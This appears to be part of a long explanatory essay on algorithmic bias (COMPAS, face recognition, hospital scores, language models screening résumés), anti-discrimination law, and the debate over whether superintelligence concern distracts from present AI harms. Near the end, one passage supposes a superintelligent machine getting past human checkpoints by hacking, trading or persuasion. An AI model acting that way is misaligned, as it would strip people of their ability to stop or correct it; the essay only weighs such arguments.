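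A more accurate program would reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false-positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 4%. But COMPAS predicted new arrests correctly only 61% of the time, and there may not be much room for improvement. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched its accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

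Unless the two groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, someone has to choose between the two kinds of fairness. A person who thinks the worst mistake is to jail someone harmless will want equal false-positive rates, while a judge who needs a rating to mean the same thing for both groups will want equal positive predictive value. Better engineering can't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

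### Harms with names attached

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that AI was already harming people who faced discrimination, whatever might happen with superintelligence. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, made a similar case that year in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. They and others pointed out that anyone could document these harms and name the people who suffered them, while superintelligence was still a conjecture.

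O'Neil described Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded teacher in Washington whose school district dismissed her in 2011, largely because of a score that a program had calculated from her pupils' test results. ProPublica published a news story with its analysis, describing Brisha Borden, whom COMPAS rated high-risk after she took a child's bicycle, and Vernon Prater, an experienced criminal whom it rated low-risk. Borden was not charged with any new crime, while Prater went to prison for eight years for a later burglary. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because a face-recognition program had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a picture of a shoplifter.

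Crawford and O'Neil were right about the difference, on the evidence of the late 2010s. Researchers could check a claim about the health-care score against medical records, and they had nothing similar for claims about superintelligence. But the evidence for unequal errors was stronger than the evidence for how much harm they caused. ProPublica did not measure how many extra days anyone spent in jail because of a rating, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not study what happened to the people the programs misclassified. The health-care study came closest to measuring harm, because the score helped determine who got extra care.

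The critics also needed to compare the programs with the people who would otherwise make these decisions. Chouldechova warned against giving up on risk scores because of bad headlines, since a large body of research had found them more accurate than professional judgment. In 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City's records that a program could jail up to 42% fewer defendants before trial without any increase in crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. That was a simulation, but it shows that a biased program can still be fairer than the judges it advises, which is a reason to repair such programs rather than ban them all.

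None of this is relevant to whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Crawford also called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from bias, which is a separate claim discussed in the next section.

### What happened after the audits

The companies in *Gender Shades* responded quickly. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested their programs again in August 2018 and published the results in 2019. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and one from a smaller company, Kairos, 22.5%.

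The contrast suggests that public criticism made a difference, and that the original errors were not very hard to fix. But this was not a controlled experiment. The comparison group had only two companies, and the three original companies knew which kind of photographs to prepare for. People may also not want such a program even if it works equally well on everyone. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the gender feature.

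The health-care score was also fairly easy to improve. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted costs with predicted health. The new score removed 84% of the bias, which the researchers measured as how much more chronic illness black patients had than white patients with the same score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings came from one program at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data address the concern about a single centre, but they still cover only one program.

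Later researchers have tried to catch this kind of mistake before a program goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets, such as total costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and picks the one that produces the least bias. The method needed the records of only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

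These repairs were possible because researchers had a better measure than the one the program used. They could tell from medical records who was ill, and from a parliament's website which members were women. Nobody has a comparable record of crimes that the police never solved, so the same approach would help much less with COMPAS. Auditors also need access to a program's results, which the secrecy described in the previous section often prevents.

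### Language models and job applicants

Employers now use language models to sort job applications, and researchers test the models for bias by changing only the name on a résumé. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models generally scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and black men lower than anyone else. An and colleagues estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

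To test for bias among human recruiters, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent more than 80,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. They found that applicants with distinctively black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that the models' bias is not very different from what applicants already faced. But one model can screen applicants for thousands of employers, so someone it marks down may face the same bias everywhere she applies.

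The direction of the bias also depends on the details of the test. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked well in artificial tests but failed when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the best 10% of applicants. The models then favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

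Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models internally. They found the patterns in a model's calculations that corresponded to race and gender, then neutralised them while the model ran. This reduced the differences to less than 2.5% in every case, and usually to less than 1%, with little loss of ability. The method requires access to those calculations, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have. It also removes only the direct effect of race and gender. A model that learned from hiring records to undervalue the experience women tend to have will still put women at a disadvantage.

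Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. In another 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using recommendations from a simulated AI system. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

### What the law requires

Anti-discrimination law already covers decisions made with AI. American employers can be liable for a hiring test that disadvantages one race or sex without a good business reason, even if they did not intend to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. The following month, a federal judge in California let a claim against the software company Workday proceed on behalf of people across the country. The claim is that Workday's screening tools discriminated against older applicants.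 Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and has forbidden uses that have a discriminatory effect.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace a person's judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does.

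The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but most of those on bias are not yet in force. The Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers as high-risk. According to National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026), employers who use such systems will have to tell their workers, provide human oversight, keep logs and watch for discriminatory effects. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now August 2, 2028.

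The same amendment makes audits easier in one respect. A company can't tell whether its program disadvantages a particular ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and European data-protection law strictly limits the use of such information. Previously, the Act let only developers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias. Now developers and users of any AI system may do so, but only where strictly necessary. Negotiators put that condition back into the text, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

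Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed the requirements without fixing that problem. People who want stronger protection object instead that the delay leaves applicants relying on older equality and data-protection law for another 16 months. Under that law, a rejected applicant must first produce facts that suggest discrimination, but the employer or its software supplier usually holds the records that would contain them.

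## Whether present harms are more tractable, and whether the two concerns compete

In October 2016, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Many sceptics agreed, and their case usually combined three claims: present harms are more certain, they are easier to reduce, and attention to superintelligence takes resources away from work on them.

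Documented cases can show that a harm is certain, but not that anyone can prevent it, as with deaths from an incurable disease. To show that a harm is easier to reduce, someone has to measure what extra money or work achieves. The two concerns compete for resources only if people who give more attention to superintelligence do less about present harms than they otherwise would.

Present harms are better documented than the risk from superintelligence, although the evidence is much stronger for biased hospital scores than for feeds that control people's politics. How easy these harms are to reduce varies. Companies quickly improved some biased programs once researchers had measured the bias, but no engineer can make COMPAS satisfy both tests of fairness. People also tend to fix the easiest problems first, so further spending may achieve less than early successes suggest.

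Nobody can measure how far research has reduced the danger from a machine that doesn't exist. That was a good reason in 2016 to prefer working on present harms, where people could find out whether their work had succeeded, but it doesn't show that work on superintelligence achieves less.

### A calculation that can go either way

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to find out where money and work do the most good, often compare problems by multiplying their size, tractability and neglectedness. Size is the total harm a problem causes. Tractability is how much of the problem would be solved by a 1% increase in current spending on it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which a fixed sum would increase that spending, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

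Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend. It can help fix faulty hospital programs that will otherwise cause 20,000 deaths, or it can pay for research on superintelligence, which has a probability p of killing all 8 billion people. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Hospital programs | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Size (expected deaths) | 20,000 | 8 billion × p |
| Current spending | $100 million | $10 million |
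| Increase from another $1 million | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved by each 1% increase | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 40 | 80,000 × p |

If p is 1%, the research prevents 800 expected deaths, 20 times as many as the hospital work. If p is 0.01%, it prevents only 8, and the foundation should fix the hospital programs. The two options prevent the same number of expected deaths when p is 0.05%.

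The effectiveness of the research is also a guess. If it were a hundred times lower, the research would be the better choice only if the probability of catastrophe were above one in 20, so even someone who put the danger at 1% should choose the hospitals. A person can therefore take superintelligence seriously and still have good reason to work on bias. But if the foundation also counted a trillion future people who would never live if humanity went extinct, the original figures would favour the research at any probability above about one in 250,000.

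Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website, distrusted this kind of arithmetic. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, he complained that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" could justify neglecting malaria, war and everything else. He compared the promise to save all of future humanity to an excuse he remembered from communism, that people had to put up with shortages until the authorities had fixed the world.

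In a 2023 *Noema* article, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, as Etzioni had. They argued that anyone who accepts the wager should become a monk, and that anyone who accepts the AI version should want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Since most AI researchers want neither, they concluded that most researchers must consider extinction very unlikely.

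The comparison does not fit the table, where the answer depends on the probability. The inference about researchers is also weak, because someone who thinks the danger is considerable may still believe that bombing data centres would be wrong or wouldn't work.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defended the more modest principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He conceded that people could use the principle to forbid almost anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, but replied that experts' estimates of the danger from AI were far from tiny.

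The surveys of AI researchers support him on that point. But his principle shows only that the danger deserves attention, not that it deserves more than other problems. The tiny number in the table is the effect of the money, which reduces the chance of catastrophe by one part in 100,000. No survey of researchers can supply that figure, so the complaint about guesswork still has force even if the danger is large.

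Richards and colleagues also noted that the world spends relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because they are so unlikely. Still, in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to see whether it could change the asteroid's path, in a mission that cost more than $300 million. An unlikely disaster can thus justify a modest programme without becoming a global priority. Similarly, Richards and his co-authors accepted some research on extinction from AI but objected to ranking that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

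### Suspicion about who is worried

Cegłowski also made what he called the "outside argument" for doubt. If people in robes come to your door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is about to arrive, he argued, you should trust your sense that they belong to a cult. He thought belief in superintelligence had features of a religion, including a godlike being, eternal life and an urgent need for money. He also thought the belief encouraged rich technologists to see themselves as heroes entitled to run the world.

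This is reasonable advice for someone who can't judge the arguments, because most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, but it is less useful to someone who can. Cegłowski seems to have recognised this, since he spent the first half of his talk on the arguments themselves.

In December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay that the fear of superintelligence was a kind of projection. In his view, Silicon Valley's billionaires imagined a machine that would stop at nothing to reach its goal because they ran their own companies that way. He wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" and that the real danger was runaway capitalism.

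Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines might both pursue one goal while ignoring the rest of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he argued that the resemblance was not evidence against the danger from AI, any more than calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole is evidence against the existence of black holes. He also argued that Chiang had the history wrong, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

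Alexander was right that the origin of an idea cannot refute it. But several of his readers commented that Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism and had used AI only as a comparison. On that reading, Chiang's essay gives a further reason to worry about AI, because companies under pressure to make money will choose the objectives of the most powerful machines.

Scepticism about a risk can serve commercial interests too. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and fossil-fuel companies later promoted doubt about climate change. They could delay regulation by making the science look unsettled, without having to prove that their products were safe. AI companies could gain from the same tactic. Doubt about superintelligence would be harder to dispel, because nobody can test a machine before it exists and many of the leading experts work for the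 companies that might build it.

University researchers have a different interest. In 1973, a report by the mathematician James Lighthill on the field's broken promises led to deep cuts in British funding for AI. Researchers who remember such episodes may play down grand predictions to protect their field's reputation.

In 2018, there were only hints of this. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most seemed to be arguing in good faith. A company can also gain by exaggerating the danger, because this makes it look responsible and its products powerful. If self-interest can explain both positions, it doesn't help much in deciding which is right.

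### Does one worry drive out the other?

Cegłowski compared people who worry about superintelligence to atomic bomb scientists who worry only about whether the bomb will ignite the atmosphere, and forget that they are making nuclear weapons. But the scientists who built the bomb considered both dangers. They calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and in 1945 some physicists on the project also sent the government a report on how to control nuclear weapons.

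Richards and colleagues gave a better account of how distraction might happen. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people decide what to pay attention to partly by watching one another. A survey of sceptical arguments by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, published a few months earlier, had taken the opposite view, that this scarcity was illusory and AI safety was not an either-or matter. Attention is limited, but someone who becomes interested in one danger from AI may take time from an unrelated interest, such as football, rather than from other dangers of AI. Finding out which happens more often requires evidence.

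Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, looked for the effect in individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

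As expected, the stories about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

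One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, with a P value of 0.051. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points.

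This is good evidence that reading a few alarming stories does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such stories. The participants could also rate every danger as serious without giving anything up, while a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

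Extinction may not attract more attention than present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting action. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, which gave them a practical reason to want an accurate answer but also a stake in how people campaign.

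### Money and laws

The available funding figures do not show a decline in support for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

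Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the distraction argument to claim that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future machines. They found little evidence that such talk has these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

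They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported but allowed that there might be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check most of their examples.

A more serious weakness of the examples is that nobody knows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk, so funding for work on bias might have grown even faster had extinction not been discussed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with harms to democracy, rights and fairness. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This is the clearest example of a public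 body dropping work on a present harm in favour of graver risks, although the government emphasised crime and national security rather than superintelligence.

Other decisions suggest that governments can address both. In the autumn of 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within a few weeks. The European Union delayed its rules on biased hiring programs because technical standards were late and businesses wanted lighter regulation. Concern about superintelligence had little to do with it. Pressure from businesses has probably done more to hold back laws on present harms than Bostrom's writing has.

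### Attempts to join the two

Several researchers thought it was a mistake to divide the field between concern about present AI and concern about future AI. In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, proposed dividing it instead between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. He thought the second group could work together on professional norms, technical research and policies that would improve both present and future systems. He advised them to emphasise present AI, because more researchers and officials cared about it.

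Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in 2019 that the two concerns were connected, partly because early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. Price quotes them on this "strong path dependence". For example, a regulator set up to inspect hiring programs will already have trained staff and legal powers when more capable systems arrive.

In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects come and how long they last, how certain they are, and how extreme. The answers need not go together. For example, a dictator could use existing face-recognition software to stay in power for generations, an extreme and lasting harm from an ordinary program. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly suggests ways existing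 kinds of AI could increase existential risks from other sources.

Experts' worries do not divide neatly into present harms and superintelligence either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of them, the centralisation of power by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities in AI systems by 21.6%. Even the most common choice was far from a consensus, at about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had chosen at random.

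Some critics argue that work on familiar problems would make special work on superintelligence unnecessary. One version, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "argument from human frailty", holds that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, malicious or short-sighted, and that there are already good reasons to guard against those failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as frailty, the argument is true of any technology and gives no guidance. If only some decisions count, they argue, people need to study catastrophes to find out which.

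Another version of the argument relies on checkpoints. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would want to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without them, and people would have many chances to stop before then. Swoboda and colleagues answer that such a machine could get what it needed by hacking, trading or persuasion, and that developers might not recognise the last safe point before building one. The first reply assumes abilities that Pinker and others dispute. The second is more convincing, because companies under competitive pressure have a reason to decide that the last safe point is still ahead.

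Joining the two agendas works best when one remedy serves both, such as a way to see what a model is doing, and fails when the remedies conflict. Limiting the public release of powerful models might keep a dangerous one from reckless users, but Richards and colleagues point out that it could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. In this case, the two concerns compete even if there is enough attention and money for both.

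### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took up this conflict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet. Such tools can transform society, but slowly, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into useful products and get people to change how they work. They thought that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they considered superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

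They therefore recommended resilience, meaning that societies should get better at withstanding and recovering from AI's effects. They argued that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make AI's ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon surpass the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far harder to understand than electricity. A later reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but like Chiang's remarks about billionaires, it is a weak argument.

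The evidence so far does not settle the matter. The attack on Hugging Face shows that keeping control of AI is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but better isolation and security, which are forms of resilience, might have prevented it. AI has sped up AI research, though apparently not enough yet for the speedup to sustain itself. Resilience is useful on either view, but it would not be enough if AI improved faster than people could strengthen their defences.

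Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such disputes depend more on people's assumptions about the history of technology than on technical facts. They place a heavy burden of proof on those who say that AI will inevitably transform society, while Price places it on those who dismiss the danger. Both can be right, because a prediction that is far from proven can still justify precautions.

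The case for treating AI as normal also gives little reason to neglect present harms. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the case does not extend to laws against problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor had become known for writing about such problems in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. But they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were renaming the newsletter and would spend more time on AI's medium-term future, so in their case, at least, the argument about the future did take attention away from the present.
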